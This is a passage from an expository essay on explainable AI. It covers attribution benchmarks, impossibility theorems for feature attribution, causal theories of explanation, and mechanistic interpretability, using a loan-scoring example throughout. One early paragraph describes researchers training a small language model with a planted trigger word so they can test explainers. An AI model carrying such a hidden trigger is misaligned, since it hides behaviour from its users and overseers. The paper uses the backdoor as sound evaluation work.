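Researchers can make such benchmarks by building the model themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and compared the explainers' numbers with the correct ones. When the network computed a weighted sum, as the loan model does, every method was right or very nearly right.

The methods did worse when one feature cancelled another. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the handmade network, the cancellation reduced the gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods assigned no importance to either feature. A method that estimates Shapley values by adding features in many sampled orders had less than a third of their error, because it also tried the features separately.

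The benchmark also exposed a bug in a popular library's version of the DeepLIFT method, which had an average error of 62.9 on a task where the correct procedure has an error of zero. Without a known answer to compare against, users would probably have blamed the model or accepted the numbers.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, so a good explainer should put all the weight on that word. They tested two versions of the model, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks.

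| Method | Share of weight on the trigger word, more reliable model | Less reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The simplest method performed best, and it was perfect on the more reliable model. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways of estimating the same quantity, so much of the gap between them is probably estimation error. The second column is harder to interpret because the explainers may have failed, or the less reliable model may have been responding to other words as well. When a model learns its behaviour from training, its designers don't know exactly what the correct explanation is.

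Results from one kind of model don't transfer well to another. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explainers on models of molecules that follow known rules. Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods were among the best, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. Even Integrated Gradients sometimes failed, in one case giving more weight to an irrelevant carbon atom than to part of the chemical group that the model was detecting. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no method was best across all its tests on tabular data. For the internal features of a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores only moderately tracked the size of the effect of changing a feature, and hardly tracked its direction.

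These benchmarks are the best available evidence about which methods work, but they favour some methods over others. In most of their tests on tables, Lee and colleagues defined the correct numbers by replacing each input with a reference value, usually zero, which gives an advantage to methods that do something similar. They acknowledge that a method that works on handmade networks may not work on real ones.

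### What a correctly computed attribution can fail to tell

An explainer with no bugs or estimation errors may still not answer the user's question. SHAP gives Finn's debt a contribution of about +15.7 because his debt of 5 is far below the average. More debt would lower his score, but someone might take the positive contribution to mean that more debt would raise it. A reader who knew that the model was a weighted sum could recover the weight of −2 by dividing 15.7 by the gap between Finn's debt and the average.

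Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for more flexible models there may be nothing to recover. Their theorem covers methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference case, or its average output over several. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would have in a model of its own.

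Suppose two lenders each use a model whose only input is income, and the models score five equally common incomes as follows.

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 39 | 9 | 11 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 41 | 11 | 9 |
| 60 | 35 | 35 |

The average score is 20 for both lenders, so both give an income of 40 a contribution of 10 − 20 = −10. But a small raise would help with lender A and hurt with lender B. The applicant wants to know what happens close to 40, but the contribution doesn't show this difference because it depends on scores far from 40. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

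The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the case being explained, and some of the reference cases must lie outside that neighbourhood. The kind of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a wide range of behaviours elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, there are two models that each show one of the behaviours but have identical attributions. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

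This result concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

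People do rely on attributions in ways the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival result. Values near zero don't establish this for flexible models. Even in the simple loan model, an applicant with exactly average debt would get a contribution of zero for debt, although the model counts debt double.

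Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so the method is practical for Ana's two figures but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph.

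## Causal explanation and what makes it deeper

Running a model on changed inputs shows what its output depends on, and causal theories hold that an explanation should supply this kind of information. The usual argument for them uses the example of a flagpole and its shadow. Suppose the flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is at 45 degrees, so the shadow is also 10 metres long. The length of the shadow can be deduced from the height and the angle, or the height from the shadow and the angle. Both deductions are valid, but only the first explains anything, because the shadow does not cause the flagpole's height.

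Causal theories explain the difference in terms of what would happen if someone changed the pole or the shadow. Sawing 2 metres off the pole would shorten the shadow to 8 metres, but shortening the shadow with a floodlight would leave the pole's height unchanged.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies this idea to AI and points out that the direction of explanation can reverse inside a program. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of the shadow explains the program's output. Likewise, if a model infers an illness from a prescription, the prescription explains the model's diagnosis, even though the illness came first.

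### Woodward's conditions

The theory that Buijsman uses is James Woodward's, which relies on the notion of an intervention. Roughly, an intervention changes one variable without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. Woodward's full definition has four conditions. A change I is an intervention on a variable X, with respect to an outcome Y, if

1. I causes X to take its new value;
2. X then depends only on I, and no longer on its usual causes;
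3. I affects Y only through X;
4. I is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.

Suppose an engineer overwrites the debt of 15 in Ana's application with 10. The debt figure no longer depends on what Ana owes, and the edit can affect her score only through that figure. Ana's second job failed the third condition because it also affected her score through the car loan. The fourth condition matters when the engineer edits many applications. If she lowered only the debts of high earners, lower debt would go together with higher income, and nobody could tell which had raised the approval rate.

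Woodward then defines explanation. To explain why Y took the value y, one gives a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and states that X took the value x. This is an explanation if and only if

1. these statements, and the statement that Y took the value y, are true or approximately true;
2. according to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
3. some intervention would change X to another value, and G correctly gives the resulting value of Y, which differs from y.

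For Ana, G can be the scoring rule together with the threshold of 20. It correctly gives a refusal at her actual debt of 15. At a debt of 10 it gives an approval, and the model would approve her.

The third condition rules out the letter about Ana's eight months in her job, since no change to her employment history would alter the result. It also rules out the explanation in an old counterexample that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses, where a man is said not to get pregnant because he takes birth control pills. People who take the pills rarely get pregnant, which supports the conclusion, but he would not have got pregnant without them either.

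The conditions are otherwise undemanding. G does not have to be a law of nature, so Páez's complaint that a trained model is too particular to supply laws is not an objection here. G can also have exceptions. One crude rule is that the model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 10. Read only as a claim about how Ana's result depends on her debt, this rule is correct for every debt she could have, as long as her income stays at 40. It even meets the third condition for Eve, whose income is 35. The rule is wrong about what would happen if her debt were 10 but right about a debt of 7, and the condition requires only one correct case. The rule cannot explain Cleo's result, because it gets that result wrong.

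### Which methods produce explanations

Buijsman asks which existing methods provide such a generalisation and at least one case in which the output would have been different.

| What the method supplies | Loan example | Does it explain? |
|---|---|---|
| A decision tree or a set of rules | The tree described below | Yes, if it covers cases with a different result |
| A saliency map or a feature ranking | Income mattered most, then debt | Not by itself |
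| A single counterfactual | With a debt of 10, Ana would have got the loan | Only if it suggests a generalisation |
| A rule with separate counterfactuals | Refused at a debt of 15; approved at debts below 9 | Almost |

A decision tree qualifies almost automatically, because its other branches describe what would have happened in other cases. One tree for the loan model approves anyone with a debt of 10 or less, refuses anyone with a debt of more than 20, and approves those in between only if their income is at least 50. This tree is right about all six applicants, and it correctly implies that either a debt of 10 or an income of 50 would have got Ana the loan. It is still an approximation, because it refuses someone with an income of 44 and a debt of 12, whom the model approves.

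A rule that covers only one kind of result does not qualify as an explanation. Buijsman criticises Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts a model's response. Such a rule could specify all the images that a classifier labels "robin". He compares this to giving a child who asks why a bird is a robin a long list of robin sightings. "Because it has a distinctive red breast" is a better answer, since it implies that a bird without one would be something else.

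Saliency maps and feature rankings show which variables matter but not how they matter. Buijsman still thinks they are useful. If a map shows that a classifier relies on the sky to identify tanks, that alone tells its developers that something is wrong. He puts partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies, in the same group. That seems too strict, because these plots can give a correct generalisation about how the output changes. For the loan score, the plot for debt would be a straight line that falls by 2 for every thousand of debt. Such plots can be inaccurate and mislead when features interact, but they still describe how the output changes.

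Buijsman argues against relying on single counterfactuals as explanations, using the example of a window broken by a baseball. One could explain the break by saying that the window would have survived a slower ball. This helps mainly because the listener can guess the generalisation behind it, that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. It is equally true that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first. Someone who doesn't know the physics learns very little from this.

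Buijsman mentions a similar case in which an image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual is very close to the original, but the viewer still has to work out why the shovel's colour should matter. User studies also suggest that people learn more from rules than from a few counterfactual cases, at least about which factors mattered.

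LORE, introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), falls in between. It invents applicants similar to the real one, aiming for equal numbers with the same and the opposite result, and fits a decision tree to the model's decisions about them. It then extracts from the tree a rule for the actual decision and counterfactual rules that change as few of the applicant's features as possible. In Buijsman's example, LORE gives one rule for refusing a young clerk with an income of 800 and no car, and another for approving incomes above 900, but neither covers an income of 850. He concludes that LORE comes close but does not fit the definition, because no single generalisation covers both the actual case and a counterfactual one.

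The gap is not essential to the method. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, the tree refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job, because the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule approves people over 25 who want 5,000 or less, so no age or amount falls between the two rules. The applicant still cannot tell from these rules what would happen if only their age changed. The tree contains the answer, so a lender could show applicants the relevant part of it.

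A more serious problem is that the tree, like any surrogate, can be wrong about the model, and Woodward's third condition requires a correct answer about the model itself. Someone has to check the tree's answer by running the model on the changed application.

### Answering more what-if questions

Some explanations meet Woodward's conditions but are still shallow. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the shallower "the car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal". For them, an explanation is deeper when its generalisation stays correct under a wider range of changes, and so can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

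We can compare four explanations of Ana's refusal in this way. The last is the scoring rule with a variable threshold, so the model approves anyone whose score reaches whatever threshold the lender sets.

| What if ... | One counterfactual (debt of 10) | Debt rule | Scoring rule | Scoring rule with variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her debt were 10? | right | right | right | right |
| her debt were 12? | no answer | right | right | right |
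| her income were 50? | no answer | wrong | right | right |
| the threshold were 10? | no answer | wrong | wrong | right |

Each of the last two columns improves on the one before by turning a background condition into a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. Galileo's law relates how far an object falls to how long it takes, but it works only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet as variables, so they also work on Mars. Ana's income is a fixed background condition in the debt rule, like the Earth's mass and radius in Galileo's law.

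They also require a generalisation to hold close to the actual case, not just at scattered points, since even a formula that fluctuates wildly will sometimes be right by chance. By this standard, the debt rule may not explain Eve's refusal. As her debt falls from 12, the rule is wrong at every value from 10 down to just above 7.5, and becomes right again at 7.5.

Buijsman also counts accuracy as a dimension of depth. If only low-density cholesterol is harmful, an explanation that names it is better than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", even when both are right about a particular patient. But accuracy can conflict with range. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, a formula fitted directly to observations often predicts better within its own domain than a deeper theory. So Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, slightly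 more accurate one.

### Scope across models

Buijsman also wants explanations to cover more than one model. His example is a classifier that recognises a fish called the tench by looking for human fingers, because anglers like to be photographed holding a tench. One could explain this by saying that fingers and tench went together in the training pictures, so relying on fingers was the easiest way for the classifier to become more accurate. The same explanation works for a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. To measure accuracy over several models, Buijsman takes the average of

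(G(b, x) − b(x))²

over every model b and input x under consideration, where b(x) is the model's output and G(b, x) is what the generalisation predicts.

This conflicts with the theory he is building on. Hitchcock and Woodward say that generality about other objects is the wrong sort of generality for depth. If we join Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases, the combined law applies to more things than either of its parts, but it explains the fall of a stone no better than Galileo's law alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a neural circuit that biologists have found in one kind of animal. If they later find it in many others, they learn nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on.

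Hitchcock and Woodward seem to be right about this. If a hundred other lenders adopted the same formula, that would not improve anyone's explanation of Ana's refusal. The tench explanation is good for a different reason, which Buijsman also gives. It treats the training data as something that could have been different, so developers can infer that pictures of tench without fingers would probably produce a better classifier. Its success with other models is evidence that it is true, but it is deeper because it includes the training data as a variable. Buijsman accepts that covering more algorithms may not help unless they are relevant to the one in question, and he leaves open how to define relevance.

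### How abstract the variables should be

A complete list of a model's inputs and outputs would answer every what-if question about its inputs, but hardly anyone would call it a good explanation. Buijsman thinks this is partly because it lacks abstract variables. In the standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", which suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson card.

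One variable is more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's, but not the other way round. Red is more abstract than scarlet, for example, because a scarlet card must be red but a red card can be another shade. "Her debt was above 10" is likewise more abstract than "her debt was exactly 15", and it is a better explanation of Ana's refusal. Buijsman would explain why the classifier labelled the photograph "banana" by moving from a list of yellow pixels to the yellow shovel, and then to the fact that the picture is mostly yellow.

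Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory cannot justify these preferences. Woodward tried to justify them by requiring that a cause be proportional to its effect, which means roughly that it contains just enough detail to account for the effect. But whether a cause is proportional depends on which alternatives its variable allows. Suppose the only alternative to scarlet is cyan, a greenish blue. Then scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so each value of the cause matches one value of the effect. This variable is as proportional as one with the values red and not red, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer red.

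Her example also weakens Buijsman's verdict on single counterfactuals. She counts the scarlet-or-cyan explanation as meeting Woodward's minimum conditions. If it does, so does the explanation that Ana's debt was 15 rather than 10. A single counterfactual would then still be an explanation, though a very shallow one.

Franklin-Hall argues that it would go too far to fix this by requiring the cause to cover all the possibilities, including crimson, green and purple. The pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. Under that requirement, the best explanation would be that the pigeon saw something red, or got food, a tickle or an electric current. This covers more possibilities than "the card was red", but it is clearly a worse explanation.

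Blanchard (2020) defends Woodward in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* by comparing what the explanations leave out. The red explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan one, because changing the card to cyan is one way of making it not red. The long explanation omits some of what the red one contains, because it leaves open that the pigeon pecked because of a tickle, in which case changing the card would have made no difference. The red explanation rules this out by implying that a change of colour alone would have prevented the peck. Since explanations, on Woodward's theory, aim to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, the theory gives no reason to prefer the long explanation.

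Buijsman follows Blanchard but also requires variables to be specific. A variable is not specific enough if it combines several factors and one of them, at its actual value, determines the outcome whatever the values of the others. For example, if the card is red, the pigeon will peck with or without food, so food does not belong in the explanation. Buijsman puts specificity first and uses abstractness to choose between equally specific explanations.

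Suppose Ana's lender also refuses incomplete forms and applicants under 18. It could truthfully tell her that she failed at least one of its criteria. That statement covers every reason for refusal, but she couldn't learn from it that paying off some debt would have been enough. The requirement rules out such letters but not the score, even though the score also combines two factors, income and debt. Ana's debt of 15 doesn't determine the outcome on its own, so both factors belong in the explanation.

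The right level of abstraction also depends on what needs explaining. Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. If a journalist asked why the lender refuses people, its full list of criteria would likewise be a reasonable answer.

### Relevance and control

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, objects to measuring depth by what-if questions at all. His example is Kepler's second law, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation uses a general theorem about rotation, which relies on the exact relation between force and acceleration. Under this theorem, a planet's angular momentum changes only if a force has a turning effect about the sun. The sun's gravity has no such effect because it pulls straight towards the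 sun. The angular momentum therefore stays constant, and so does the rate at which the line sweeps out area.

Newton gave another explanation, using triangles. Without any force, the planet would move in a straight line at constant speed, and the triangles it swept out in equal times would have equal areas. A pull of any strength towards the sun shifts the far corner of each triangle parallel to its base, which leaves the area unchanged.

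Woodward's measure cannot rank these explanations, because each answers questions that the other does not. The theorem shows how the areas would change if other forces acted on the planet. Newton's argument shows that the law would still hold if forces produced different accelerations than they do, as long as the change in motion was in the direction of the force. Imbert thinks Newton's explanation is better because it leaves out facts that make no difference to the law. He proposes that an explanation is deeper when it shows that the outcome would still have occurred in a wider range of circumstances. He admits that this measure is not enough by itself, because it would make every fact its own best explanation.

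In the loan model, the exact multiplier on debt is irrelevant to Ana's refusal, just as the strength of gravity is irrelevant to Kepler's law. The model multiplies debt by 2, but with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, she would have been below the threshold with any multiplier above 1⅓. An auditor who wanted to know whether a small error in the multiplier could have caused the refusal would learn more from that range than from the exact value. But Ana needs the exact value to work out how much debt to pay off. Imbert concedes that Woodward's measure suits people who want to control an outcome. That includes most applicants and engineers, so his objection matters less in explainable AI than it might in physics.

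### Mathematical explanations

In his later chapter on models as mathematical objects, Buijsman withdraws part of this causal account. He now thinks that, strictly speaking, models contain no causes. If a faulty chip changes an output, that is a fact about the chip, not the model. He argues that Woodward's conditions on interventions still make sense for a model if we replace causation with dependence.

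But this brings back the flagpole problem. With the equation score = income − 2 × debt, we can calculate Ana's score from her debt or her debt from her score. Counterfactual methods also work backwards, from a desired output to an input. Buijsman argues that the debt explains the score, and not the reverse, because of the order of the steps. Any computer that runs the model has to read the debt before it can calculate the score, and overwriting the score partway through would not change the debt.

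This works, though it relies on the causes inside the computer to determine the direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that on Woodward's theory, computational explanations already count as causal if they correctly describe how intervening on the inputs changes the outputs. So for questions like Ana's, it makes little practical difference whether we call the explanation causal.

It matters more when the explanation is a limit that no model can escape. Buijsman's example is a result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that, except in special cases, a model cannot satisfy certain common definitions of fairness between two groups all at once. Simple arithmetic gives a result of the same kind. Suppose half the borrowers in one group will default, and a fifth of those in another. A model flags 80% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else, in both groups alike. It then flags

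0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of the first group

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of the second group

If two groups default at different rates, a model that flags defaulters at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for non-defaulters, will flag a larger share of one group than the other. The only exception is a model that flags defaulters and non-defaulters equally often, which would be useless. A developer who keeps retraining the model and finding this gap will not learn why from its weights, because every useful model that meets the same conditions would have one.

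We can still use the arithmetic to answer a what-if question, since the gap would vanish if both groups defaulted at the same rate. But nobody can intervene on the arithmetic that connects the default rates to the gap, even though somebody might change the rates themselves. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that every explanation has to let us answer what-if questions, and that an explanation may be non-causal when those answers do not describe the effects of interventions.

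## Causal explanation of a network's inner workings

Ana's what-if questions concern her income and her debt, and the scoring rule answers all of them. It leaves open how the lender's computer arrives at the score. Two different programs could do it:

Program 1: h = 2 × debt, then score = income − h

Program 2: h = income − debt, then score = h − debt

As with the two versions of the model in the reply to Páez, no one could tell these programs apart using only data on applicants and their scores. But suppose Ben has the same income as Ana, 40, and a debt of 8. An engineer can run Ben's application, note the value of h, and copy that value into Ana's run halfway through.

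| | Ana's h | Ben's h | Ana's score with Ben's h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 30 | 16 | 40 − 16 = 24 | approved |
| Program 2 | 25 | 32 | 32 − 15 = 17 | refused |

In Program 1, h carries all the program's information about debt, so after the swap Ana's run finishes as if she owed 8. Program 2 reads her own debt again afterward, and she falls short.

The difference between the two programs doesn't affect Ana, but it matters to an engineer who has to modify the program. To count debt three times, the engineer would change the 2 in Program 1 but add another subtraction to Program 2. The difference between mechanisms matters more in a trained network, because nobody can test every input, and two mechanisms that give the same outputs on all the tested inputs may give different outputs on the others.

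### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention, and it is an intervention in roughly Woodward's sense. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used such swaps to test whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, guesses which parts of the network hold the algorithm's variables, makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and checks whether their outputs still agree over many pairs of inputs.

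If they do, the algorithm may be a causal abstraction of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, paraphrase the definition that Geiger and colleagues use. A high-level model, such as Program 1, is an abstraction of a low-level one, such as a network, if we can divide the low-level variables into groups so that

1. each group corresponds to a high-level variable;
2. interventions on the groups correspond systematically to interventions on the high-level variables.

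Suppose the lender trains a tiny network with three internal units, u, v and w. After training, u holds the income, v and w each hold the debt, and the network computes

score = u − v − w

Real networks are rarely this tidy. We can let v and w together stand for "twice the debt". Copying both from Ben's run into Ana's gives 40 − 8 − 8 = 24, as Program 1 predicts. Copying only v gives 17, because w still holds Ana's debt. So the test will fail if a researcher has the right algorithm but picks the wrong group of units.

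### Faithfulness at every step

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. If the lender's computer runs Program 1, Program 2 is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to it.

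Read literally, this definition is too strict. A program could store the plain debt as h and double it later, so that Ana's h would be 15 instead of 30. Most people would call that the same method as Program 1 in different units, but the intermediate values don't match. Anyone applying the definition therefore needs a way to translate between the explanation's values and the model's, and the choice of translation causes trouble later.

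Matching values are also not enough, because a network can hold a value that it never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deal with this separately, by adopting three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent something. For activations to represent an applicant's debt:

- someone must be able to work out the debt from them (information);
- removing that information must make the model worse at its task (use);
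- replacing it must be able to make the model mistake the applicant for someone with a different debt (misrepresentation).

The swap from Ben to Ana tests the last of these directly.

They then set four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic at all.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not the software around it | "The chatbot looked Ana up in an outdated database" |
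| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows the causes step by step, without gaps | "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | "The network uses whatever information it needs" |

The aether and tungsten examples come from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Under their first condition, a valid mechanistic explanation may not explain what a user saw, because people mostly deal with a whole system, in which a network works alongside prompts, search tools and sometimes other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They also count a language model's written reasoning as evidence about the system, not the network, and say that explanations outside their definition can still be useful.

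Ayonrinde and Jaburi's approach also assumes that people can understand the variables a network uses. A network might rely on quantities that humans have no concept for and could not learn to understand. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is their name for the hope that such cases are rare or never matter much. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this principle holds, and they present it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute.

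### Virtues for choosing between explanations

A complete record of every step in the computation is always available as an explanation of any output. It is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could learn much from it, which is also the problem with the list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues defended. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need grounds for preferring one faithful explanation to another.

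They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, which is how probable the explanation makes the observed data, and co-explanation, which is how much better it accounts for several observations together than for each alone. They take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn, where a fruitful explanation also fits data that its authors had not seen. The use of general laws comes from Hempel's tradition, and falsifiability and being hard to vary come from Karl Popper and David Deutsch. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

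An explanation is hard to vary if people can't easily adjust it to fit whatever they observe. Formally, E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity, such as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. "Local" means that no small edit to E would raise the value.

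We can try this on the crude rule "refuse if debt exceeds 10". Suppose the rule gives each verdict it predicts a probability of 0.9. It is right about five applicants and wrong about Cleo, so

Acc = 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

If someone adds "except for an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 15" to the rule, it fits all six verdicts. Acc rises to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, which is a gain of 3.2 bits with logarithms to base 2. But writing down two numbers below 64 alone takes 12 bits, so the exception lowers hv by about 9.

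The formula is right to penalise this excuse, but it would probably also penalise the correct scoring rule. With only six applicants, the correct rule gains the same 3.2 bits and takes more bits than that to add to the crude one. With 600 applicants and the same rate of error, the gain would be about 317 bits, far more than the correct rule takes to add. So a false explanation can be hard to vary when there is little data. The result also depends on how we measure complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question for the field.

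The formula also cannot distinguish between Programs 1 and 2 if the data consist only of verdicts, because both predict every verdict and are about equally long. The data must also include the results of swaps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit explanations, which trace a behaviour to a small part of the network, accurate and falsifiable. But circuit researchers usually study each task separately, with little attention to general laws or to parts that several tasks share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think more highly of compact proofs, a way of testing explanations. Jaburi had helped to apply this method in an earlier study.

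### Two accounts of the same networks

There are 120 ways to rearrange five items. Several teams have trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two of these rearrangements and output the single one equivalent to doing one after the other. Mathematicians understand this task completely, so it should be an easy case for finding out what a network is doing.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks combine rearrangements by matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have standard ways to assign a matrix, or table of numbers, to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The evidence for this was good. Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted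 for 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs, and deleting the rest did not worsen its performance. The network's tables for its inputs could have used 120 dimensions but used 17, the number required by the two kinds of matrix involved.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that check where a single item ends up. Suppose a neuron checks whether item 1 ends in position 5. It gives the five positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first rearrangement puts item 1 in some position, and the second moves the contents of some position to position 5. The neuron subtracts one position's number from the other's, and the result is zero exactly when they are the same position, in which case item 1 does end in position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and position,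 are enough to identify the answer. (A coset, in this example, is the set of all rearrangements that put a given item in a given position.)

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 trained networks and recording the average accuracy.

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the codes for the first and second rearrangement | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one code | 0% |
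| Reverse the signs of both codes | 100% |
| Replace the neurons' usual response with the absolute value | 100% |

The coset account predicts these results. Reversing both signs keeps every zero at zero, while reversing only one prevents the cancellation. The last row is the most striking. Each neuron normally outputs zero when its total is negative, so it misses some of the cases where the item is in the wrong place. Taking the absolute value restores those cases, and the networks' average loss, a measure of their error, did fall to a tiny fraction of its earlier value. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

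Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two mechanisms as mutually inconsistent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out precisely how the neurons combine. Each rearrangement of the five items can be written as a matrix that moves five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one per item, just as the rearrangement moves the items. A neuron that follows a single arrow therefore uses entries of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and responds only to where one item goes, as Stander and colleagues had found.

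This account also explained why the first team had seen networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, a result that had puzzled them. A complete mechanism needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs for 100 networks. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the idealised version scores the right answer above the others, and how far the real network's outputs could stray from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the deviation, the real network must be right.

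| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| The explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average over all the networks, but the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not match their explanation, so the test had exposed a gap in their understanding. But a guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, since they concede that they may have been too pessimistic when they translated the coset account into a proof.

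They also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. So the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results that agreed with it were only weak evidence for it. An intervention supports an explanation when rival explanations predict a different result, as when Program 1 gives Ana 24 and Program 2 gives her 17.

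The first two teams' claims about what the networks were doing can fairly be called "mutually inconsistent", but their observations of the neurons cannot. It is still discouraging that it took three teams to get this far with a network of one hidden layer, and that the best account covers about half the networks tested. Nobody yet knows how to make compact proofs informative for much larger models. Explaining a large model completely is a far more ambitious goal, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since stopped pursuing it.

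### Several mechanisms in one network

Wu and colleagues could combine two accounts into a fuller one. Sometimes the accounts are all correct as they stand, and more experiments of the same kind would give no reason to prefer one. One example is the lender's three-unit network, which computes u − v − w.

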